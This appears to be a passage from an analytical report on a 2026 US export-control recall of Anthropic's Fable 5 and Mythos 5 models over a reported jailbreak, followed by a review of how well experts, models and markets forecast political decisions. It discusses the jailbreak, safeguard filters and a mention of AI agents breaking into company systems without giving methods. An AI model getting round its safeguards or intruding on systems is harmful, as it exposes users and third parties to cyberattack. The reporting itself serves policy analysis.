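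Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of major American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30 the department lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

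### What the two sides said

David Sacks gave the administration's account on X on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that officials had told Amodei about the jailbreak and that they imposed the controls "reluctantly" because Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration wanted Fable 5 back on general sale as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw, and he denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. A White House official added that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

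The officials also had a reasonable complaint that Amodei was inconsistent. They had heard him compare the dangers of his technology to those of a nuclear bomb. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on June 10 he called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models. Two days later, by the officials' account, he asked for more time and information but would not agree to take his own product down.

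Anthropic thought the danger was slight. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. After reviewing what it believed was the underlying report, the company said that other models on the market could find the same minor vulnerabilities. It also said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over them would stop nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

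The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had and whether officials ever offered to work with the company. A senior White House official said officials had imposed the controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". The person close to Anthropic said there was no begging, "just a declared 90 minute deadline". About four hours passed between Amodei's first call and the letter, so both a long argument and a 90-minute deadline could have fit. Nobody has published a recording or transcript that would settle the dispute.

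Lutnick also cited a danger beyond the jailbreak in his letter, which was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

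Herrera and Nolan, drawing on *The Washington Post*, trace that suspicion to a dispute some weeks earlier. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials believed had ties to China. Anthropic cut the firm off when asked, but the NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*. The *Post*'s anonymous sources deserve some extra caution here, because Amazon's tip matters less if the controls were coming anyway.

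### Seven explanations

A rational government might have pulled the models even if it thought the flaw was probably harmless. Suppose a serious flaw would cause 50 units of damage a day and a shutdown would cause 2. Officials should then shut the models down if they think the chance of a serious flaw is above 4%. An official who put the chance at 10% on June 12 would act immediately, then lift the order once tests lowered that estimate to 2%. On this explanation, the quick reversal doesn't show that the order was a mistake.

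The bureaucratic model best explains the odd form of the order. Officials wanted Fable 5 off the market but had no established procedure for recalling an AI model. Export law was the closest available tool, and it covers foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the chip controls, can privately notify a single company that it needs a license. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that such a notice does not need approval from the other departments that review export licenses, according to S&P Global (2026). Even so, the tool was a poor fit. The department had never used this power under a 2018 law, and export lawyers doubt that it covers a model that stays in the United States while customers use it over the internet.

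Personalist rule would explain the small group, the phone calls and the absence of any wider review. Trump approved the order, and his appointees could act on it within hours. But in the reporting, he only approved the order and chose Lutnick to coordinate. Bessent and Cairncross did most of the arguing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI policy, became involved because of Bessent's worries about banks. This looks more like a few senior officials persuading Trump than him imposing his will on them.

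Ideology explains the export controls poorly. The administration's AI strategy was to spread American AI around the world, but the controls cut off every foreign customer, including allied governments. Cameron Kerry, a former acting Commerce secretary, argues that the administration undermined its own plan (Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*). Ten days before the controls, Trump had signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing. Export law separates Americans from foreigners whatever officials believe, so the fact that the controls did so is weak evidence of a different conviction, such as distrust of foreigners.

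Officials could have acted in bad faith by using the jailbreak as a pretext to take control over the release of new models, a power Congress had not given them. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not share their models voluntarily. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Both remarks describe what the government gained, but they do not show that officials were seeking it on June 12.

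The case for impulse rests on the timetable. The order came only a day after Jassy's call, and officials acted before Anthropic's engineers had gone through the evidence with them. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from a risk evaluation. The call could still have triggered the decision, and a one-day evaluation leaves little time to test rival models for comparison.

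Hostility to Anthropic is easy to document among people around the administration. Sacks had accused the company of a "regulatory capture" strategy the previous October, and Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. Hostile officials may have read an ambiguous report in the worst light rather than invented the threat, much as strongly nationalistic people in experiments see malice in countries they dislike.

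### The facts that separate them

Later tests went largely in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists several weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the jailbreak's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing center, the renamed AI Safety Institute, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

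This weakens the security explanation, because the government left GPT-5.5 on sale. A defender of the order could answer that a jailbreak with a harmless result can still be dangerous, since the same method might have gotten something worse from a stronger model. Anthropic says the jailbreak gave access to no ability unique to Mythos. The public knows the NSA's view only from officials who said the agency supported them.

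The jailbreak doesn't explain as well why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully, so a hole in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from approved organizations. Fear that one of those organizations had links to China would be a reason, so the security explanation works only if officials also had this fear. They may have had it and not mentioned it to Anthropic that day.

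The list of people who made the decision is evidence against a simple grudge. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that Bessent and Wiles met Amodei in April to discuss Mythos, and that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon fight separate. Both officials also took part in the June decision. The press has not named Hegseth or Sacks among the officials who joined the meeting or the calls.

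The most useful evidence came two weeks later, when the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26 OpenAI released it to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) concluded that officials were no longer singling Anthropic out. The White House later cleared a general release for July 9, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). The limited preview thus lasted 13 days, while Fable 5 was off the market for 19.

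OpenAI still had an easier time. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month, received a request instead of an order, and faced no threat of prosecution. None of its customers lost access to a product. Some of that difference came from timing, since Fable 5 was already on sale. By late June, critics had also spent two weeks attacking the treatment of Anthropic, so any officials with a grudge would have had a reason to look even-handed.

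The government lifted the controls on mild terms. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. The published terms contain no apology and no concession on the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so officials who wanted to hurt it could have done so by leaving the controls in place through the summer.

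In the table, a plus sign means a fact fits an explanation better than expected by chance, a minus sign means it counts against the explanation, and a zero means it makes little difference. "Pretext" here means a hidden wish for control over new models.

| Fact | Security | Agency tools | Leader's circle | Ideology | Pretext | Impulse | Animus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had only hours of warning | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | + | + |
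| The NSA reportedly wanted controls before Fable 5's release | + | + | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0 |
| Other models on sale found the same vulnerabilities | − | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + | + |
| The order also covered Mythos 5 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | + |
| The order cut off allies | − | + | 0 | − | 0 | + | 0 |
| No other department reviewed the order formally | 0 | + | + | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| Bessent and Wiles had rebuilt relations in April | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | − |
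| Officials asked for limits on GPT-5.6 | + | 0 | 0 | − | + | − | − |
| The controls ended after a repair and promises of access | + | 0 | 0 | + | + | 0 | − |

The columns for agency tools and the leader's circle contain no minus signs because these two explanations cover how officials acted and who took part, which is compatible with almost any motive. The other five explanations compete more directly, and the evidence weakens three of them. Until the final reversal, officials did the opposite of what an ideology of deregulation and exports would lead us to expect. Impulse may explain why the order came on that Friday, but it cannot explain the NSA's earlier campaign or a similar request to OpenAI. Animus alone would not have produced that request or such easy terms.

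Animus may still have played a part. Suppose an observer began with even odds between a security response and animus. If the limits on GPT-5.6 were three times as likely under a security response as under animus, the odds rise to 3 to 1 in favor of a security response. If officials were two and a half times as likely under animus to recall one company's model and leave equally capable rivals alone, the odds fall to 1.2 to 1. The ratios are guesses, and hostility and fear can work together. A senior official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" over the flaw had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials who trusted the company more might have given it the weekend.

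A security response and a pretext remain the hardest explanations to tell apart, because a government afraid of hacking and one that wanted power over the industry would both want to test GPT-5.6 and see Anthropic's next model early. Drafts of Lutnick's letter from before June 11 would show whether officials had chosen the remedy before they heard of the jailbreak. A future case could also help if a company repaired a flaw but refused to give the government early access. Officials concerned only about that flaw would let the model back on sale.

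### What people expected in mid-June

All seven explanations are easier to write in December than they would have been on June 11. Someone who believed the administration feared cyberattacks could have predicted more intervention, but would have had no particular reason to expect an export ban that week. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the order "baffling", partly because the administration was loosening its controls on chips for China at the same time.

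After the order was issued, traders on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket bet on when it would end. Their predictions can be scored because the price of a bet serves as a rough probability. The Brier score is the square of the gap between that probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The figures come from Kalshi, CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) and CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026).

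| Event | Market and date | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 back for US customers by June 22 | Polymarket, June 15 | 59.5% | No | 0.35 |
| Fable 5 back for US customers by July 1 | Polymarket, June 15 | 78.5% | Yes | 0.05 |
| Ban on foreign use lifted by June 30 | Polymarket, June 17 | 29.5% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Access restored before July 1 | Kalshi, about June 17 | 57% | No | 0.32 |
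| Access restored before July 10 | Kalshi, about June 17 | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Access restored before July 17 | Kalshi, about June 17 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |

The average is 0.23, barely better than answering 50% each time. But all six bets concern one episode, and small differences in timing change the result. The average would have been 0.21 if Anthropic had restored access a day sooner. The bet on the foreign ban also had only 190 traders.

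The traders were right that the shutdown would probably be short. They put the chance of a return by mid-July at 75%, which suggests they thought a lasting grudge or a settled policy of keeping the models from foreigners was unlikely. But they misjudged how the shutdown would end. They thought Anthropic was more likely to restore some access by June 30 than Washington was to drop the foreign ban by then, perhaps because they expected Americans to get Fable 5 back first. The ban ended on June 30, and everyone got access the next day.

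Predictions in words did somewhat better, though most were vaguer. Sacks's account implied that the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the flaw, and it did. *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026) reported that a senior White House official expected a settlement to take longer than a few days, and it did. But both men were on the side that controlled the outcome, so their accuracy is better evidence of the administration's intentions than of forecasting skill. Sacks's accuracy is modest evidence that he meant what he wrote.

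Chris Cauri, Anthropic's head of international business, said on June 18 that he was "very confident" the models would return "in the coming days". He was too optimistic, since a few American organizations got Mythos 5 back after eight days and the public waited 13 for Fable 5. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said only that the order would be bad news for American technology companies if it proved "more than a temporary blip". Nobody can score his forecast, because he gave no probability that the order would last that long.

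The research firm Gartner made the best outside prediction. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported its June 15 warning that the government's intervention probably would not be the last. The request to OpenAI became public ten days later. The match is imperfect, because Gartner was discussing a ban on a model that customers already used, and GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale. Still, an analyst who blamed the whole affair on a feud with Anthropic would have had no reason to expect the request to OpenAI.

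## How well experts, formal models and markets predict political decisions

Gartner's June warning that Washington would intervene again was a good forecast, but a single success could be luck. To judge whether experts, models or markets can predict political decisions, researchers need many forecasts, preferably with probabilities, and a rule for scoring them.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual rule is the Brier score, which also served for the bets on Fable 5. Lower is better, and confident mistakes cost a lot. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, the score is:

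- (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens
- (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not

Forecasters can expect their best score under this rule if they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by reporting 100%.

Easy questions also produce low scores. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 crises a 1% chance of ending in war, and one of them does. The average score is about 0.01, which looks excellent, even though the forecaster rated that crisis no riskier than the others. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with simple baselines, such as always predicting no change or always giving the event's base rate (how often it usually happens).

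### What Tetlock's experts could predict

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). The predictions covered subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war between countries. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, according to a summary in Cato Unbound.

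Experts' political forecasts beat chance, so Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject many people's conclusion that political expertise is worthless. But the experts struggled to beat base rates when they predicted changes of leader or policy, and specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. Analysts of AI most want to predict changes of policy.

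Tetlock also found that experts who explained most events with one big theory predicted less accurately than those who combined several ideas and changed their minds readily. That finding counts equally against using the rational-actor model for everything and against explaining every decision by a president's ego.

Tetlock and colleagues later scored some much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, they had asked small groups, of 13 and 34 people, whether particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also predicted changes to national borders. These are the average Brier scores over all three periods:

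| | Specialists | Others | Always giving the overall base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| **Borders** | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Knowledge of nuclear weapons programs helped forecasters, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage. When forecasts looked 20 years further ahead, the average error score rose by about 0.04 on nuclear weapons and 0.10 on borders. The results depend on few events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. AI policy moves much faster, so these scores don't suggest that anybody could forecast it 25 years ahead.

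### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasts over shorter periods have a better record. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. One question, cited in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

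The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won each year by a wide margin. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to finding talented forecasters, training them in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the best together, and combining their forecasts with better formulas. None of these practices requires a particular theory of what governments want.

The organizers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, so we can learn little from the tournament about decisions that hardly anyone would have thought to ask about, such as using export law to recall an AI model.

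The best forecasters, known as superforecasters, do not always beat specialists. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

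### A bargaining model that makes predictions

The strongest evidence for rational-choice prediction comes from the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who has forecast political bargaining with a computer model since the early 1980s. His original model works roughly as follows:

1. Experts place each player on a scale of possible outcomes. They also score how much influence the player has and how much it cares about the issue, which he calls salience.
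2. For each pair of players, the model estimates who would win a contest. Every other player backs the side closer to its own position, and its support counts for more if it has more influence, cares more, or strongly prefers one side.
3. Each player compares the expected utility of pressing the other to change its position with that of leaving it alone. A rival that cares little about the issue is more likely to give in.
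4. If both expect to gain from a challenge, they clash. If one has the upper hand, the other compromises or gives in. If neither expects to gain, nothing happens.
5. Players move to the positions they have accepted, and the process repeats. The forecast is the position that would beat every other in a vote weighted by influence and salience.

Scholz, Calbert and Smith's *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* reproduces the inputs for one case, a negotiation among ten European countries over how long to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars. Germany wanted four years and France wanted ten. Multiplying each country's influence by its salience and adding the results gives 24.8 for the countries that wanted four years and 33.6 for those that wanted ten. Three countries wanted seven years, halfway between the two, so they backed neither side. Germany's chance of winning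 a contest with France was therefore 24.8 ÷ (24.8 + 33.6), or 42%.

France's salience was 60 out of 100, which in the model means a 60% chance of resisting. So Germany's overall chance of getting its way was 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.42, or about 65%. The same calculation gives France a 66% chance against Germany, so each could expect to gain by pressing the other.

The countries settled on 8.83 years. The model's forecast was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks went on slightly longer. An average of the ten opening positions, weighted by influence and salience, is 7.4 years. The model's bargaining steps improved the forecast in this case, though Bueno de Mesquita chose the case as an illustration.

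### Who checked the model

Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, reported that the model was right about 90% of the time. Later summaries put the number of cases at more than 1,700. The Hoover Institution quotes him as saying that the agency made its test forecasts before the events happened. That makes the record impressive, because the model could not have been fitted to the outcomes. Feder was also an enthusiastic user of the model, and he told Science News, in *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, that he had run it well over a thousand times.

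Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, concedes that the meaning of "90%" accuracy is unclear because most of the assessments do not explain how they measured it. Kesten Green, who studies role-play as a forecasting method, objected that the experts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita answers that the model was more precise. By Feder's count, it predicted the exact outcome about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts. Feder also reported that when the model's predictions differed from the experts', the model was right.

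A test on decisions of the European Union was less flattering. It compared the original model and a newer one with the weighted average of the players' opening positions, which involves no bargaining at all. The errors are percentages of the full scale, with every player given equal influence:

| Method | Median error, 9 issues | Mean error, 9 issues | Median error, 162 issues | Mean error, 162 issues |
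|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weighted average** | 12.5 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 22.5 |
| **Original model** | 18.5 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| **Newer model** | 7.7 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 22.8 |

The simple average clearly beat the original model. The newer model did best on the nine issues for which it had all its inputs, but on the larger set it did about as well as the average. Bueno de Mesquita points out that the larger set lacked one input, each player's resolve, and that EU members cooperate and trade favors more than his models assume. Both points are fair, but nine issues are too few to show that the newer model is better.

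Scholz and colleagues, who worked at Australia's defense research organization, tried to rebuild the original model from Bueno de Mesquita's publications. They matched most of the published results for the emissions case but failed completely with a second example. Some countries moved from one kind of relationship to another when the researchers changed the assumed probability that the status quo would continue. The forecast stayed at 9.9 years for four rounds, fell to 7.4 and then rose to 9.6, so the result depended on when the analyst stopped. They could not assess how Bueno de Mesquita questions experts, because he had not published his method.

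Those interviews matter to the dispute over rational actors because the experts estimate what each player wants and how much it cares, and their estimates can reflect vanity, ideology or a grudge without mentioning them. The newer model's score for resolve can even represent a true believer who will accept no compromise. The model's success is therefore good evidence that people bargain sensibly given their positions, but not that an analyst can deduce those positions from wealth, security or power.

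The model also requires a question whose possible answers can be placed on a single scale. An analyst could have placed the Pentagon and Anthropic on a scale from no restrictions on Claude to many, and the newer model might have predicted that the Pentagon would resort to coercion. But it would not have predicted whether the Pentagon would use a supply chain designation or the Defense Production Act.

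### The thin record on AI policy

Nobody appears to have scored a large set of forecasts of the AI policy decisions of 2025 and 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus reviewed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%. But those questions covered AI in general, and the review predates these decisions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey about the technology, not governments. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun a three-year panel of AI experts, LEAP, which has not yet produced a scored record on policy.

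The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own past predictions and gives half credit for partial successes. In editions up to 2024, it scored 67% on six policy predictions, 38% on four about geopolitics and 75% on ten about industry. One more success would have raised the geopolitics score to 63%, so the difference may be due to chance. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so a Brier score can't be calculated.

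The authors say their misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. One of their successes, the 2023 prediction that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments, was close to a forecast of no change.

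The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecaster's judgment. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covered 2026, and in a July copy of the page, 820 forecasters put the chance at 21%. Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI models a month earlier, so the forecasters evidently doubted that it was strong enough to count.

### Right direction, wrong date or legal instrument

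The general direction of the administration's campaign against state AI laws was easier to predict than its details. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The House passed it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (MeriTalk, 2025). In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The following March, the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of them, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

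A forecaster would have been right throughout to expect the administration to keep attacking state laws, but wrong to expect the moratorium to become law. State of AI predicted an executive order that the Supreme Court would find unconstitutional. The order arrived within two months, but *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* (2026), by the same writers, notes that the prediction about the Court remained open.

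Prediction markets show a similar pattern. Traders on Polymarket were much better at judging whether Fable 5 would return than when. The prices below come from Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) and Orrery's pages on two related bets:

| Fable 5 back by | Date of price | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | June 24 | 41% | No | 0.17 |
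| July 3 | June 30 | about 24% | Yes | 0.58 |
| August 31 | June 24 | 93% | Yes | 0.005 |

On June 30, the day Washington lifted the controls, traders still thought Fable 5 would probably not be back within three days. Prices in small markets can also move quickly when little money is traded. In mid-June, the market-implied chance that the government would lift the ban on foreign use by June 30 fell from 49% to 29.5% in a little over a day, with only about $12,000 traded, according to CryptoSlate.

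Forecasts of whether the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk would survive are hard to score. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, reported in March 2026 that traders saw a 28% chance that it would. One court has since ruled against the Pentagon under one law, and another has upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a second. The forecast scores 0.08 if the first ruling decides the bet and 0.52 if the second does. Traders could have judged the government's conduct well and still scored badly because they expected the wrong law to matter.

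The column made a better prediction about coalitions. Hegseth's order to military contractors might have cut Anthropic off from the data centers it needed, but the column argued that the order would probably not stand. Lawyers doubted that it was legal, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft had large investments in Anthropic and good lobbyists. Government lawyers later conceded that the order had no legal basis. Lobbying may also have played a part, but knowing the law and who would lose money was enough to predict the result.

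Reversals may also be predictable as a class. The administration lifted its ban on H20 sales to China after three months, revived the AI order 12 days after cancelling it, and ended the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. An analyst who noticed this should give any sudden restriction a substantial chance of a quick reversal. But Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic have both lasted. No one seems to have published a count of all such decisions, so we don't know whether the base rate of quick reversals is nearer 20% or 60%.

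An accurate market is also weak evidence that outsiders can predict a decision, because some traders may already know what was decided. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* (2026) describes a Polymarket account, probably about a week old, whose owner turned $33,000 into $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president before American forces seized him. In the 24 hours before American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, traders placed more than 300 bets of at least $1,000.

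### The political predictions in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario has a partial track record on technology but none on politics. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, though most of the group's descriptive predictions were on schedule. It did not grade political decisions, and the scenario's governments do little before 2026.

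In the scenario's chapters on 2026, China's leader nationalizes AI research and gathers much of the country's computing power at one protected site. China has made no such visible change. The scenario also has the Pentagon quietly begin contracting directly with the leading American company in late 2026. The Pentagon did hire leading AI companies, as predicted, but it had already signed with Anthropic in July 2025. The scenario did not include the Pentagon trying to blacklist one of its main suppliers, or the Commerce Department taking a model off the market.

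A scenario describes one possible future without giving each event a probability, so these comparisons are not a score. Most of the scenario's political events are also set in 2027. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's similar prediction that the US government will launch a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 is still open.

The investment firm Radical Ventures (2025) had predicted that Trump and Musk would fall out that year and that this would affect AI policy. They fell out in June. To support the second prediction, the firm argued that Musk would have obstructed OpenAI and favored more regulation if he had kept his influence, but nobody can check this. The forecast suggests that knowing the people involved can help forecasters when reasoning from interests alone would mislead them, but it is one success from a list of predictions on many subjects.

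### Leicht's forecast and the talks with China

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, predicted that governments would not build serious international AI rules before a crisis. He argues that the United States wants little from other countries on AI, and that neither it nor China wants to expose its best models to inspectors. He adds that governments disagree about how important AI is, and that their views change faster than diplomats can negotiate. He instead expects leaders to make narrow, hurried deals after something goes wrong, such as a cyberattack or the spread of dangerous AI to rogue groups.

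This forecast relies mostly on interests, but it does not assume that governments understand them. Leicht points out that India and the European Union barely fought over their treatment under Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, even though the rule would have limited India's and some EU members' access to advanced chips.

The United States and China began negotiating in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans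 must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included this.

Much of this fits Leicht's forecast. The talks are between two governments, the leaders are in charge, and neither side has announced inspections or limits on development. The talks also followed a summer in which AI agents broke into companies' systems. But the two governments agreed to the incident channel, a modest preventive measure, before any AI catastrophe, and Leicht expected such early institution-building to fail.

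Leicht gave no probability or deadline, and "meaningful" governance could mean almost anything, so the prediction can't be scored. A version that could be scored is that, by the end of 2027, the two countries will have signed a text that limits some kind of AI development and lets each side check the other's compliance. The vague promises made in November are a reason to put the probability well below 50%. An analyst could then adjust that estimate for what is known about Trump and Xi, and the outcome would show whether the adjustment had helped.

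## Role-play exercises and simulated leaders

An analyst who doesn't know how much a leader's vanity or temper should change a forecast can ask people to act out the decision. The New Zealand company Contact Energy tried this around 1999, when the government was splitting up the electricity industry. Its executives played the managers of rival companies in trading simulations. The way they played conflicted so much with their beliefs about the market that they ignored the result. A manager later said the exercise had "already foretold the future".

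Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story and then tests whether it was a fluke.

### Role-players against game theorists

Green chose six real conflicts that few people would recognize and wrote or borrowed a short description of each, with a list of three to six possible decisions. Some 290 people with no special knowledge read the descriptions and picked the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one game theorists, asked to use their expertise, did the same. Another 933 people, mostly students, acted the conflicts out. Each read the description of a single role, met the other players and negotiated until the group decided or ran out of time. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

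The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking money from a government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer's proposal to a distributor | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| Football players' share of revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company and its consumers | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
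| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Most role-plays ended in the right decision in five of the six conflicts, but there were only two in which at least half of the game theorists were right.

The game theorists may not have been a fair sample. Green wrote to 558 of them, and most of those who declined said they were too busy, though six said game theory was not appropriate for these problems. Five economics students later read the participants' explanations and rated how far they had applied game theory, giving an average of 2.2 out of 10. The experiment therefore tested how game theorists forecast, which is not quite the same as testing a formal model. Neither long experience nor extra time made the game theorists noticeably more accurate.

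Game theorists' advantage over unaided judgement came from the drug company case, in which consumers took no part in the decision. *Role Play Works* reports that without that case, game theorists were right 28% of the time and people using unaided judgement 27%. Green borrows a possible explanation from the economist Herbert Gintis, who argues that people act out of calculated self-interest in anonymous markets but not when they have to deal with each other.

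*Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) argued that the design had favored game theory and that game theory's small advantage might be an illusion. Armstrong had an interest in the result, because about three-quarters of the role-plays came from his own earlier research. But he is supported by the follow-up, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), which added three conflicts of the types that game theorists preferred. Across eight conflicts, game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using their own judgement 32%, and role-players 62%. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested people who systematically compared each dispute with similar past disputes, and they were right 45% of the time.

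These results don't transfer easily to AI policy. None of the first six conflicts was between two governments. Everyone also chose from a list that contained the right answer, and few people would have put an export ban on such a list for Fable 5.

The role-players also knew nothing about the real people's characters. In eight of the 17 groups that played the steel investment, Green gave the chairman's part to a "natural leader" and two other parts to students who were good with numbers. Five of those eight groups reached the right decision, as did five of the other nine. So role-play seems to have captured something that experts missed when they reasoned from a written description, though nobody had to imitate a particular person's temper. The pressures of the role and of meeting an opponent were apparently enough. This supports critics who think formal analysis leaves too much out, but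 not the narrower claim that the missing element is personality.

### Playing out the race to advanced AI

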